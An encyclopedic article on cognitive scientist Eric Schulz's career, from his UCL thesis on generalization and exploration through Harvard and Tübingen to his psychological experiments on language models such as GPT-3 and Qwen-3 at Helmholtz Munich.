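# Eric Schulz: career and research from University College London to Helmholtz Munich

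## Education, posts and collaborators

Eric Schulz is a cognitive scientist who directs the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich, a German public research centre for health and the environment. He is also Professor of Machine Psychology at the Technical University of Munich. Researchers in machine psychology study AI systems with experiments and models from psychology. They give a program the kind of task that psychologists give human volunteers, then analyse its choices in the same way.

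Schulz began by studying human volunteers. His doctoral work and the papers of the following years are about how people generalize, which means using limited past experience to judge or act in a new situation, and how they explore when they do not yet know which option is best. Later he gave similar experiments to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and helped build Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments. Much of this later work uses tasks from the earlier studies and shares co-authors with them.

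### Degrees and posts

Schulz's employer profiles at Helmholtz Munich and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, both titled *Dr. Eric Schulz*, list his degrees and early posts in the same order. Neither gives years for the degrees before his doctorate, and the Helmholtz Munich profile mentions his Munich professorship without a starting date.

| When | Degree or post | Where |
|---|---|---|
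| before 2017 | Undergraduate degree in psychology | Humboldt University Berlin |
| before 2017 | MSc, cognitive and decision sciences | University College London (UCL) |
| before 2017 | MSc, applied statistics | University of Oxford |
| before 2017 | MRes, computer science | UCL |
| 29 August 2017 | PhD | UCL |
| 2017–2019 | Postdoctoral fellow | Harvard University |
| 2019–2023 | Leader of the research group "Computational Principles of Intelligence" | Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen |
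| since December 2023 | Director, Institute for Human-Centered AI | Helmholtz Munich |
| undated | Professor of Machine Psychology | Technical University of Munich |

Schulz also worked as a student assistant in Berlin at the Max Planck institute of Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies the simple rules of thumb people use to make decisions. He named the job as a formative experience in a May 2024 Helmholtz Munich interview, *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*. He remembered a "friendly, interactive, and inclusive environment" and said he still tries to have a group like Gigerenzer's.

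*Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"* (Schulz, 2018), a twelve-page summary of the thesis, gives the exact date of the doctorate. Maarten Speekenbrink supervised the work. Helmholtz Munich describes its subject as "generalization as function learning", while the Max Planck Institute describes it as generalization and exploration in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Both descriptions are right, since the thesis starts with the first subject and goes on to the second. Schulz ran 14 experiments for it and analysed them with a statistical method common in machine learning, so his master's degrees in statistics and computer science were directly useful.

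Schulz held a Data Science fellowship at Harvard. With Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum, he built computational models of how people learn and make decisions. He then chose to continue his career in Germany, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *New ways in machine learning* (2020). In December 2020 the institute still described him as a recent arrival who was building a team, although Helmholtz Munich gives 2019 as the start of his Tübingen post.

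In September 2023, Schulz won 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council to study learning in language models (University of Tübingen, *ERC Starting Grant for Eric Schulz to investigate self-learning AI systems*, 2023). He moved from Tübingen to Munich that December. In the Helmholtz Munich interview, he said he moved for the friendly research environment and the frequent contact with experts in computational health and medicine. He also mentioned the centre's growing stock of graphics processors, the chips used to train and run large models.

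Schulz was one of five winners of the Glushko Dissertation Prize in 2018. According to the Cognitive Science Society's *Glushko Dissertation Prize*, the award is for theses that reach beyond any single field of cognitive science, such as psychology, computer science, linguistics or philosophy. Winners currently receive $10,000 to spend as they like. Gershman had won the prize in 2014 for a Princeton thesis on memory.

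At Tübingen, Schulz held a Jacobs Foundation research fellowship for work on children. In the foundation's *Eric Schulz*, an undated statement of his plans that contains no results, he proposed to track how children and adults generalize and explore, and to apply the same model to clinical populations. He also wanted to have children play games such as Mastermind, in which one player works out a hidden code from feedback on each guess, and use their guesses to estimate how each child forms and tests hypotheses. He planned to study how children and adults learn simple programs from observations as well. He hoped the work would lead to learning games fitted to the individual child, and to better ways of tracking depression and the effects of therapy than questionnaires alone.

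Helmholtz Munich also reports that Schulz has more than 10,500 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 38, meaning 38 of his publications have at least 38 citations each.

### The ideas behind the experiments

A handful of concepts recur through the whole career, and most of them are already in the thesis.

Schulz opens his summary with the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 that psychology's first general law should be a law of generalization, because hardly anything happens twice in exactly the same way. On Shepard's account, a reaction to one thing carries over to another, but the effect falls exponentially as the two seem less alike. Suppose a terrier has bitten a child, and the chance that the child runs away from an animal halves with each step of difference from a terrier. The child is then half as likely to run from a dog one step away as from a terrier, a quarter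 as likely to run from a dog two steps away, and about three per cent as likely to run from a cat, which is five steps away.

Similarity of this kind does not easily explain reactions that a person has never had before. Carroll published the first studies of function learning in 1963 to show this. Function learning means learning how an output depends on an input well enough to predict outputs for new inputs. Suppose a cook has roasted a 1 kg chicken in 60 minutes and a 1.5 kg chicken in 80, and now has a 2.5 kg chicken. Copying the most similar case gives 80 minutes, which would leave the chicken undercooked. A cook who has learned the relation (20 more minutes for each extra half kilo) predicts 120 minutes, which is longer than any cooking time the cook has used before.

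In symbols, the cook is learning f in

y = f(x) + ε,

where x is the weight, y is the time, and ε is noise, such as an oven that runs hot on some days. Schulz's main premise in the thesis is that people generalize mostly by function learning. This is a stronger claim than it may look. It implies that someone who seems to be judging by resemblance often has a relation in mind, and that the shape of the relation (a straight line, a repeating wave) decides what the person will expect far from the known cases.

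The cooks and children in these examples only have to predict, but people often also have to choose, and their choices determine what they can learn. Someone who has moved to a new town and found a decent restaurant can exploit what they know by going back, or explore by trying the place across the street. Going back is safer but teaches them little. The new place may be worse, but if it is better, they can go back to it for years. Nobody does well by only exploring or only exploiting, and much of Schulz's early work is about how people balance the two.

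Researchers usually study it with a multi-armed bandit, a task in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns only from the results. The name refers to a row of slot machines, which have long been nicknamed "one-armed bandits". A commuter choosing among three routes to work faces the same problem, because taking the bridge doesn't show how long the tunnel would have taken.

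In the basic version of the task, the player has to learn about each option separately. Schulz was interested in versions where generalization helps. In one, participants chose among four planets to mine for emeralds, and before each choice they saw the current state of three environmental elements. The elements affected each planet's yield differently, so to do well, participants had to learn a function for each planet while also collecting emeralds. Similarly, a commuter might learn that rain slows traffic on the bridge but not in the tunnel.

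Researchers score such choices by regret, the difference between the reward of the best option and that of the option chosen. Suppose the commuter's three routes take 30, 35 and 45 minutes on average. Each trip by the second route then has a regret of 5 minutes, and each trip by the third has a regret of 15. Over 20 working days, a commuter who settles on the 35-minute route without trying the others loses 100 minutes, while one who tries each route once and then keeps to the fastest loses 20. Real bandits are harder because one bad morning on the best route can put the commuter off it for good, so a sensible player may need to try each option several times. The experimenter who set up the task can calculate regret, but the commuter cannot, because the calculation requires knowing the best option.

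Schulz's later work involves large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program that tunes its many adjustable numbers on examples. It learns from text to predict what comes next, as a phone keyboard does on a tiny scale when it offers "soon" after "see you". By adding its prediction to the text and predicting again, a large model can write whole answers. Researchers can therefore run psychological experiments on it. They describe the slot machines in words, ask for a choice, and read the choice from the reply.

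Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Similarly, after some months of one owner's messages, a predictive keyboard begins to suggest that owner's nicknames and pet phrases while still handling ordinary English. Centaur was fine-tuned on ten million choices people made in 160 psychological experiments, according to Helmholtz's *Marcel Binz*.

### Collaborators

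Several people who belong to one stage of the career went on writing with Schulz well after it.

- Maarten Speekenbrink supervised the doctorate at UCL, which ended in 2017. He was still a co-author in 2021, on a paper about bandits in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Conference Paper (30)*, a publication list.
- Samuel Gershman belongs to the Harvard years, 2017 to 2019. Of the seven papers that the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics picks out as Schulz's important ones, Gershman is on five.
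- Joshua Tenenbaum also worked with Schulz in the Harvard years, and the two had a joint paper on function learning in 2017. His name is on a 2025 conference paper from Schulz's group about models that process both images and text.
- Charley Wu was first author of a 2018 paper with Schulz on how generalization guides exploration. By the account in TU Darmstadt's *Human thinking as a model for Artificial Intelligence*, Wu's own path ran through Berlin, Harvard and, from 2020, Tübingen; he now leads the Human and Machine Cognition Lab in Darmstadt.
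- Björn Meder worked on the same 2018 paper and on a 2019 study of how children search for rewards. The partnership continued into the Munich years with Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, a review of the field.
- Ishita Dasgupta wrote with Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman on how people learn to make inferences, in a paper of 2020. By the time of Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, where she shares first authorship, she was at Google DeepMind.
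- Marcel Binz joined as a postdoctoral researcher in Tübingen and became deputy head of the Munich institute. He and Schulz published an early psychological study of the language model GPT-3 in 2023.
- Elif Akata belongs to the language-model work of the Tübingen and Munich years, including a 2025 paper on visual cognition in a publication list of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. Zeynep Akata, a co-author of *Machine Psychology* at the Technical University of Munich, is a different person.

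Binz's contribution to the later work is the hardest to separate from Schulz's. Helmholtz Munich presents Centaur as a flagship project of Schulz's research. In *Max Planck Research Group Leader*, his application for a post in Tübingen, Binz writes that he started and led the collaboration of more than 40 researchers that built the model, and that he created its dataset, Psych-101. Applicants have reason to emphasize their own role, but Binz is also the first author of the Centaur paper, which fits his account. It seems fairest to treat Centaur as a joint product of Schulz's institute and to credit Binz with leading the work.

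Binz has since left Munich for Tübingen. Helmholtz Munich's *Marcel Binz Receives ERC Starting Grant for MIDAS* dated the move to 1 October 2026 and put his new European funding at about 1.5 million euros over five years. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, where he and Schulz first worked together, announced his research group on 29 October. He intends to build on Psych-101 there.

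## Experiments on how people generalize and explore

To test his premise about function learning, Schulz needed a model that could predict every new case without assuming that the function had a particular shape, such as a straight line. He chose Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues had shown in 2015 that it reproduces many known findings about how people learn functions. Schulz applied it to new kinds of judgement and then to choices that earn rewards.

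### Gaussian process regression and the uncertainty bonus

The method needs a measure of how similar two inputs are, known as a kernel. Schulz's usual choice was

k = exp(−distance²/λ),

where λ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1. At a distance of 1, similarity is 0.61 if λ is 2, but only 0.14 if λ is 0.5. At a distance of 2, the figures are 0.14 and practically zero. A person with a larger λ therefore generalizes more widely.

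Suppose a farmer tests one spot in an unfamiliar field and finds that it yields 10 kg more than average. With a single, exact measurement, the method predicts the surplus at another spot by multiplying these 10 kg by the similarity between the two spots. For a spot one metre away, it predicts 6.1 kg above average if λ is 2, and 1.4 kg if λ is 0.5. The measurement also reduces the uncertainty about that spot, to about 80 per cent of its earlier level if λ is 2 and to 99 per cent if λ is 0.5. As the farmer tests more spots, the method combines all the measurements, and the nearby ones generally count most.

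The uncertainty matters once the farmer has to choose where to plant. Schulz modelled such choices with the rule

u = αμ + βσ,

where u is the value of an option, μ its expected reward and σ the uncertainty about that reward. The weights α and β differ from person to person. Take α = 1, and suppose option A has an expected reward of 50 and an uncertainty of 5, while option B has 45 and 15. With β = 0, A wins by 50 to 45. With β = 1, B wins by 60 to 55. At β = 0.5 they tie at 52.5.

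Directed exploration means choosing B because little is known about it. People can also explore randomly, by making noisier choices without aiming at the unknown option. The models represent this random exploration with a setting called temperature. If A is worth 5 points more than B, a person with a temperature of 5 picks A 73 per cent of the time, and a person with a temperature of 50 picks it only 52 per cent of the time.

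### Patterns built from simple parts

One early experiment tested which functions people find easy to predict. Schulz began with a mathematical result about how quickly the method's expected error falls as observations accumulate:

error ∝ (n/v)^(−(2p−1)/2p),

where n is the number of observations, v the amount of noise and p the smoothness of the function. If p is 1, four times as many observations halve the error. If p is 3, they cut it to less than a third. Participants then rated the predictability of functions that differed in all three respects, and smoothness influenced their ratings most. Smooth but noisy functions seemed more predictable to them than wiggly functions with almost no noise.

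The kernel above assumes only that nearby inputs have similar outputs, so it cannot predict that a pattern will repeat. Other kernels represent straight lines or repeating waves, and researchers can add or multiply them to describe more complex patterns. For example, a growing town's electricity use combines a rising line with a yearly wave. Someone who recognizes both parts can predict demand several winters ahead.

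David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher, had used such combinations in 2013 in a program that finds structure in data. *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), which Schulz wrote with Tenenbaum, Duvenaud and others, tested whether people do something similar. Participants saw part of a pattern and chose the continuation that seemed best. They preferred continuations composed of simple parts to those from a flexible model that can learn almost any pattern without such parts. According to Schulz's thesis summary, they did so even when the flexible model had generated the pattern. This suggests that people bring an expectation of simple parts to the task and do not just learn it from the data.

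The same five authors published a longer paper on the subject in *Cognitive Psychology* in 2017, and it became the longest chapter of the thesis, with eight kinds of experiment. In one experiment, participants accepted or rejected a long series of proposed continuations, which let the researchers estimate what patterns each person expected. When the patterns were artificial, the answers settled on average on the combinations that had generated the patterns. In another experiment, participants drew lines by hand through clouds of dots. The model with simple parts described their drawings best, especially where the lines continued past the last dot.

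To test whether composed patterns have an advantage only because they look neater, Schulz prepared 15 functions composed of simple parts and 15 that were not, and matched the two sets on as many standard measurements as possible. Participants still learned the composed functions more easily, noticed changes in them more readily and remembered them better. Because the advantage extended to memory and perception, a preference for neat curves is a weak explanation. The experiments are less informative about which parts people use, because Schulz chose the three basic kernels in advance.

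### Searching for rewards

In the next experiments, participants earned money by finding the high points of an unknown function. Wu, Schulz and three co-authors published three of these experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2018. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Guided by generalization and uncertainty* (2019), describes all three, and Schulz's thesis includes the first two.

Participants clicked on tiles that hid rewards. Neighbouring tiles had similar rewards, and there were far more tiles than clicks. Some participants earned a bonus for their average reward and others for the highest reward they found. In two experiments, a computer generated the rewards, which varied either smoothly or roughly across the tiles. In the third, the rewards came from real harvests in 20 agricultural datasets.

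| | Row of tiles | Square grid | Crop fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| Tiles | 30 | 121 | 121 |
| Clicks per round | 5 or 10 | 20 or 40 | 20 or 40 |
| Rounds | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Best model | Function learning | Function learning, favouring nearby tiles | Function learning, favouring nearby tiles |
| Participants it described best | 56 | 61 | 48 |
| Typical β | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

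Participants earned more on smooth grids than on rough ones, as expected if they use one tile's reward to predict the rewards of its neighbours. Doubling the number of clicks did not noticeably raise their average reward, so most of the learning happened early. Participants who earned a bonus for their average reward found maximum rewards as high as those found by participants who were looking only for the maximum.

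For the thesis, Schulz compared 27 models of how people chose their tiles. Function-learning models use Gaussian process regression to generalize from one tile to others, while option-learning models learn about each tile separately. The researchers fitted each model to all but one of a person's rounds of a given length and then tested its predictions on the remaining round, so that a model could not score well just by being flexible enough to fit any data. Function learning with the uncertainty bonus predicted choices best. Removing either expected reward or uncertainty from the choice rule made predictions worse in all three experiments. The typical β was about 0.5, the value at which options A and B tie in the example above.

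The researchers generated the artificial grids with the same kind of kernel that the function-learning model assumes, which favored that model. The crop fields are a fairer test, and the result there was weaker. Participants tended to click near their previous tile, and the two kinds of model had almost the same average accuracy once both accounted for this habit. But in simulations, option-learning models improved far more slowly than people did, while function-learning models kept pace with people. The speed of human learning is therefore better evidence for generalization than how accurately the models predicted single clicks. Wu's thesis has revised learning curves for the square grid, and the journal published a correction to the paper in October 2020.

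Schulz studied the same question with the planet-mining task, which he ran in three versions of 150 trials each. In the easiest version, each environmental element had only two possible states and a linear effect on the emerald yield. In the next version the elements varied continuously, and in the hardest their effects were also nonlinear. Participants improved in all three.

Gaussian process regression with the uncertainty bonus best predicted people's choices in every version, including the two where the relation was linear and ordinary linear regression had the correct form. People apparently did not assume the relation was linear. They also explored more in the easier versions and, judging by the fitted models, attributed more of the variation to noise in the harder ones.

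### Generalizing too little

Across these tasks, people tended to treat options as less alike than they were. The grid experiments used a slightly different similarity formula, exp(−distance²/2λ²), so similarities are easier to compare than values of λ. Neighbouring tiles had a true similarity of 0.88 on smooth grids and 0.61 on rough ones. With a single row of tiles, participants behaved as if the similarity were about 0.14 in both cases. On the square grid, they behaved as if it were 0.44 for smooth grids and 0.41 for rough ones. Participants had seen four fully revealed examples before they began, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole reason. Schulz found the same tendency in two of the three planet-mining experiments.

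Simulations suggest that generalizing too little can help. The researchers generated search problems with one value of λ and had the model search them with another, trying every combination from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On average, the model did best when it underestimated λ by about 0.21. Its scores recovered as the search went on if it generalized too little, but stayed low if it generalized too much.

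A farmer who generalizes too much may give up on half a field after one poor sample, but one who generalizes too little wastes some samples and keeps learning about the field. Schulz concluded that under-generalization may be a useful feature of human behaviour, and he found the same benefit with several search strategies from machine learning. The simulations don't show why people under-generalize, though. The tendency may come from limited memory or attention and happen to be fairly harmless.

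### Children's search for rewards

Children try more options than adults, and one influential explanation is that their choices are more random. Alison Gopnik and other developmental psychologists have compared growing up to the cooling of hot metal, which gradually becomes harder to reshape. Schulz, Wu, Azzurra Ruggeri and Meder tested this explanation in *Searching for Rewards Like a Child Means Less Generalization* (2019) with 55 children aged 7 and 8, 55 aged 9 to 11, and 50 adults. Participants had 25 clicks on each grid.

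Wu reports that adults clicked on 14.5 different tiles on average, older children on 21.7 and younger children on 22.7. Adults also earned more. In the fitted model, children generalized less than adults and had a larger uncertainty bonus, but temperature did not differ reliably, which suggests that the children chose unfamiliar tiles on purpose.

The final round allowed a check that did not depend on the fitted model. After 15 clicks, participants predicted the rewards of five hidden tiles, rated their confidence and chose one of the five. Younger children were more willing than adults to choose a tile they felt unsure about, which supports the finding on directed exploration. The evidence for narrower generalization is more mixed, because the older children predicted the hidden rewards as accurately as adults. The model also predicted children's clicks less well than adults', so its estimates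 for children are less reliable.

*Development of directed and random exploration in children* (Meder, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Schulz co-authored, was a follow-up study with younger children. It tested 102 children aged 4 to 9 on a grid of 64 tiles that showed rewards as shades of red. Random exploration fell strongly with age, as the cooling account predicts, although even the youngest children also sought out uncertain tiles. The 2019 study may have missed this decline because it started at an age when most of the cooling was over.

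Somerville and colleagues, however, had found in 2017 that directed exploration increases during early adolescence. They measured whether people explore more when they have more choices left to make, which requires planning. Wu thinks both results can be right, since a child may be drawn to whatever is uncertain now without planning several steps ahead.

### Real consumer choices

Schulz and his collaborators next looked for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Their study, published in *PNAS* in 2019, analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of an online food delivery service. A later paper, *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, appears to use the same records and identifies the service as Deliveroo. It reports 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities and orders placed in February and March 2018. The records include each restaurant's price, its star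 rating and how many people had rated it before.

Schulz's team found signs of directed exploration in the orders. Customers also explored more or less depending on the average quality of restaurants in their city, and they used restaurants' features to find promising new ones. For instance, someone who has enjoyed two cheap noodle bars has some reason to try a third.

These customers were spending their own money on meals they wanted to eat, while the grid participants clicked on tiles for about eight minutes for 50 cents and a small bonus. But in the grid experiments, the researchers could calculate regret and tell whether people generalized too little. They also randomly assigned people to smooth or rough grids, so the difference in earnings must come from the grids.

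Purchase records don't allow either step. Cities with better restaurants may also have richer customers or more restaurants to choose from, and either could affect how much people explore. A customer may also try a new restaurant because of a discount, or because the usual one is closed. The laboratory findings fit a large body of everyday behaviour in the records, but the records are weaker evidence about what causes that behaviour.

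### Challenges and the 2025 review

Some later findings do not fit a fixed uncertainty bonus. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants chose between pairs of "tables" to learn about. The difference in uncertainty between the two tables predicted their choices better than how much information they could expect to gain. But participants sometimes avoided uncertainty, apparently to save mental effort. A constant positive β always makes uncertain options more attractive, so the bonus would have to vary with the situation to account for this.

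In their 2025 review, Wu and colleagues still treat Gaussian process regression with an uncertainty bonus as the best account of choices in tasks of this kind. In the studies they cover, the model also describes choices among striped patterns and among points in a network. In several of these studies, researchers fitted the model to people's choices and then used it to predict the same people's judgments about options they had not tried, including how confident they were. This is good evidence that the model captures more than clicking habits, but much of it comes from Wu and colleagues' own studies, so independent replications would be worth more than further studies of their own.

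The review also relates the theory to an older dispute over whether people generalize by rules or by similarity. People can apply a rule well beyond their past experience, but it may be hard to discover. Similarity is easy to apply, but any two things are alike in countless ways, and a person has to know which ones matter. In an orchard, an apple's colour is useful because it indicates ripeness, while a customs officer cares about its country of origin. Wu and colleagues argue that Gaussian process regression combines the two approaches. Its kernel measures similarity, but a kernel for straight lines or repeating waves also works like a rule about the function's shape, and people can combine several such rules.

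The pattern experiments in Schulz's thesis suggest that people work out what a function is made of, but its models of search assume a single all-purpose kernel from the start. Schulz was already working on a theory of search with composed functions when he summarized the thesis in 2018. Seven years later, according to the review, the field still lacks a model that discovers the structure of a problem while generalizing from it. The review also calls for experiments in which people must rely on memory, since the grids kept every earlier result on the screen, and for more work on how people generalize from what others choose.

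## The turn to language models and the experiments on them

Schulz's early plans in Tübingen were mostly about children. In his plan for the Jacobs Foundation, he mentioned AI only as something that findings about children might improve. A separate grant of 1.5 million euros from the Volkswagen Foundation had a similar aim. Researchers from three Max Planck institutes wanted to find out how curiosity helps children learn, turn the findings into algorithms and test these in robots, according to Cyber Valley's *Research team receives 1.5 million euros to develop algorithms that learn*. Schulz pointed out at the time that little was known about how children explore spontaneously.

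In 2021 he wrote a research report on how people explore in complex video games, which appears in the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics*. He was still giving talks on how children learn in 2022, but that June, months before the release of ChatGPT, he and Binz posted a psychological study of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in February 2023.

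The European Research Council grant of September 2023 made language models Schulz's main subject. The project was titled "Towards an Artificial Cognitive Science", according to the University of Tübingen. Schulz planned to find out how these systems learn, test their decisions and reasoning with text and images, and track how their abilities change across generations. He also proposed a new branch of cognitive science for artificial systems, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics reported.

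Schulz's work on language models had links to his earlier research. His 2020 paper with Dasgupta had treated inference as a skill that people learn from the problems they meet. This is close to meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. Language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's prompt. In 2023, Julian Coda-Forno, Binz, Schulz and others studied this ability using function learning. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues recount in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that GPT-3 tended to predict that outputs would rise with inputs, but that examples could change this tendency.

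### GPT-3 as a participant

Standard tests of AI mainly measure whether a model gets the right answer. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) argued that psychological experiments can also show how a model reaches its answer, because psychologists design them to distinguish between different ways of solving a problem.

They began with 12 short problems from well-known studies. In one, GPT-3 read about a politically active woman named Linda and had to say whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist. Most people choose the second answer, and so did GPT-3, although two things can't be more likely together than one of them alone. GPT-3 solved six of the 12 problems, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make.

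Small changes to the problems produced much stranger errors. When a problem stated that 15 per cent of a city's cabs were blue and 85 per cent green, GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20 per cent. In another problem, about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, it answered correctly when the cards were in the usual order, but not when Binz and Schulz rearranged them. Binz suggested in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence from a psychologist’s point of view* (2023) that GPT-3 might already have learned the Linda problem and people's usual answer to it.

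The researchers therefore moved on to tasks in which a program generated each new problem. In over 13,000 choices between two gambles, the largest of four GPT-3 versions did better than chance but worse than people. The three smaller versions did no better than chance.

Binz and Schulz also tested the largest version for six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people, and it showed three. It favoured certain outcomes, as people do when they prefer a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40. Its choices changed when the same outcomes appeared as losses instead of gains. It also gave more weight to the difference between 1 and 2 per cent than to the difference between 41 and 42 per cent. But it did not show the reflection effect, the usual human tendency to avoid risks with gains and take them with losses. (The paper's definition has these two the wrong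 way round.)

### The horizon task

The study's most direct link to Schulz's earlier work is a bandit task called the horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues had designed to separate directed from random exploration. A player faces two slot machines with unpredictable payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, which show the player either two payouts from each machine, or three from one and one from the other. The player then has either one or six free choices, and knows this number, which is called the horizon.

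Suppose machine J has paid 60, 62 and 58, and machine F has paid 55 once. With one choice left, J is the better bet, because anything the player learns about F comes too late to be useful. With six choices left, F may be worth a try. If it turns out to pay 70 on average, the player can choose it five more times.

Researchers look at the first free choice. A player who picks the less familiar machine more often when the horizon is long is using directed exploration. When the player has seen both machines equally often, picking the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. People do more of both when they have six choices left.

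GPT-3 did not do more of either. Binz and Schulz still credited it with a rudimentary form of random exploration, because it usually chose the machine with the higher average, but not always. That label is generous, since they used a setting at which the same prompt always produces the same answer.

GPT-3 nevertheless had a lower average regret than people, 2.72 against 3.24. The two did equally well in games with one free choice. In the longer games, people started with higher regret but improved more and had caught up by the end. Exploring raises regret at first, and six choices leave little time to make up for it, so a player who fails to explore doesn't do much worse on this task.

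The result was fairly stable when Binz and Schulz changed the wording. GPT-3 outperformed people on 11 of 12 versions of the prompt, and longer games never made its choices more exploratory. In some versions that replaced the casino with investment funds, it even preferred the more familiar option.

### Planning and causes

Another task tested whether GPT-3 would plan or just repeat what had worked. The player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, but it lands on the other planet 30 per cent of the time. There the player trades with an alien and may receive treasure. A player who chooses X, lands on Y by accident and finds treasure will choose X again if they repeat whatever worked, or Y if they use their knowledge of the routes. People do some of each. GPT-3 tended to switch, which is evidence of planning, and it did so again when the story was about a travelling musician with a magic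 carpet.

GPT-3 did worse at reasoning about causes. Binz and Schulz gave it two problems about substances in wine casks. One was like a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so seeing the needle fall is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down by hand is not. The other was like a light switch that turns on a lamp, which heats the room. Someone can expect the room to warm whether they flip the switch or just see that it is on. GPT-3 made the same predictions for both problems, although they stated which substance caused which, so its partly correct answers to the barometer-like problem were probably accidental.

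Binz and Schulz thought these weaknesses made sense because the model learns passively from text, while people ask questions and act on their surroundings. They concluded that "actively interacting with the world will be crucial" for matching human cognition. This was a conjecture, since they had not compared models that learned with and without interaction.

### Objections and the case for the method

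In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) welcomed the approach but wanted more explanation of why GPT-3 succeeded and failed. They acknowledged this was a lot to ask, since psychologists have worked on the same question about people for more than a century. They also doubted that GPT-3 solved the card problem as some people do, by trying out different cards in their heads, since it has no working memory for this. Its answers could match people's even if it reached them in a different way.

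This objection is strongest for the 12 short problems, where Binz and Schulz had little more than GPT-3's answers to go on. It applies less to the horizon task, which revealed a difference in strategy that they could not have seen from the scores alone. Even there, the researchers could describe what GPT-3 did much better than they could explain why it did it.

Their reply to the worry about training data is only partly convincing. GPT-3 can't have memorised payouts that a program had just generated, and it needed the examples in the prompt to do better than chance. But its training data could have included descriptions of the tasks, which were well known among psychologists.

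Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, argued that such tests should look beyond human biases. This is reasonable, because a test built around human errors can easily miss errors that people never make. The black cab error is one example, which Binz and Schulz found only by altering the original problem.

Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, named other open problems for research of this kind: closed models, unknown training data and poor reproducibility. Binz and Schulz had used GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service, so others can repeat the study only while the company offers the same model. For the two 2026 studies described below, Schulz's group used models that anyone can download, which removes the dependence on a company but doesn't reveal what text the models were trained on.

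A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's side demands can hide what a model can do. Similarly, a child may fail an arithmetic test because they don't understand the instructions.

Hagendorff and colleagues, including Binz and Schulz, nevertheless defended behavioural experiments as a fruitful way to study language models. They argued that it is important to understand how these models behave and reason because their use across society is growing. Experiments can at least show when a model behaves in a certain way, even if other methods are needed to explain why.

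The group also extended the method to social behaviour. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Elif Akata, Schulz and others had models play simple games over many rounds, so that each player could react to the other's earlier moves. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI Meets Game Theory*, GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, did well when it could pursue its own interests but had trouble coordinating with a partner. It coordinated better when the researchers prompted it to consider the other player's view before choosing.

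### Function learning in language models

With money from the European grant, Akata and colleagues then gave language models the central task of Schulz's thesis. They generated functions from Gaussian processes, some smooth and some as jagged as a graph of share prices. The models received up to 49 input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a new input. The main tests used three sizes of Qwen-3, a Chinese model family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

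The researchers compared the language models' errors with those of Gaussian process regression, which served as a near-ideal learner, and those of a method that copied the output of the nearest known input. The language models did far better than the copying method and, with enough examples, came close to Gaussian process regression. The two larger models made smaller errors than the smallest one but did not differ reliably from each other. Functions with four inputs were no harder for them than functions with one.

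Akata and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions reflected an expectation of smooth or rough functions. They calculated how likely each prediction would be for a learner with each expectation. With a single input, the predictions fitted the rough expectation best, whereas people seem to favour smooth and predictable functions. With three or four inputs, the models' predictions fitted the smooth expectation best.

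The result for single inputs is weaker than it looks. If a function is assumed to be jagged, a wide range of outputs is possible, so almost any prediction is fairly likely. When the researchers applied the same test to a Gaussian process set up for smooth functions, the results also seemed to favor rough ones. After they corrected for this, some of the language models' predictions fitted smooth functions better.

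The models' preference for functions in which similarity fades quickly with distance remained after the correction. In Schulz's tile experiments, people also behaved as if similarity faded faster than it actually did. On this measure, people and language models may be more alike than the contrast between smooth and rough suggests, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Training could change which functions the models tended to predict. The researchers trained the smallest model on smooth functions, either by showing it correct answers or by rewarding its own answers according to how close they were. Both methods reduced its errors. But training on correct answers tended to make its predictions fit jagged functions less well than before, while rewards improved the fit for both smooth and jagged functions. This is some evidence that learning by trial and error carries over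 better to new problems.

### Block towers and the value of interaction

In his May 2024 interview with Helmholtz Munich, Schulz said that GPT-4V, a model that handles images as well as text, had predicted whether block towers would stand or fall almost as accurately as people. He took this as a challenge to the belief that learning physics requires physical interaction, and the result seemed to weaken the 2023 conjecture about interaction.

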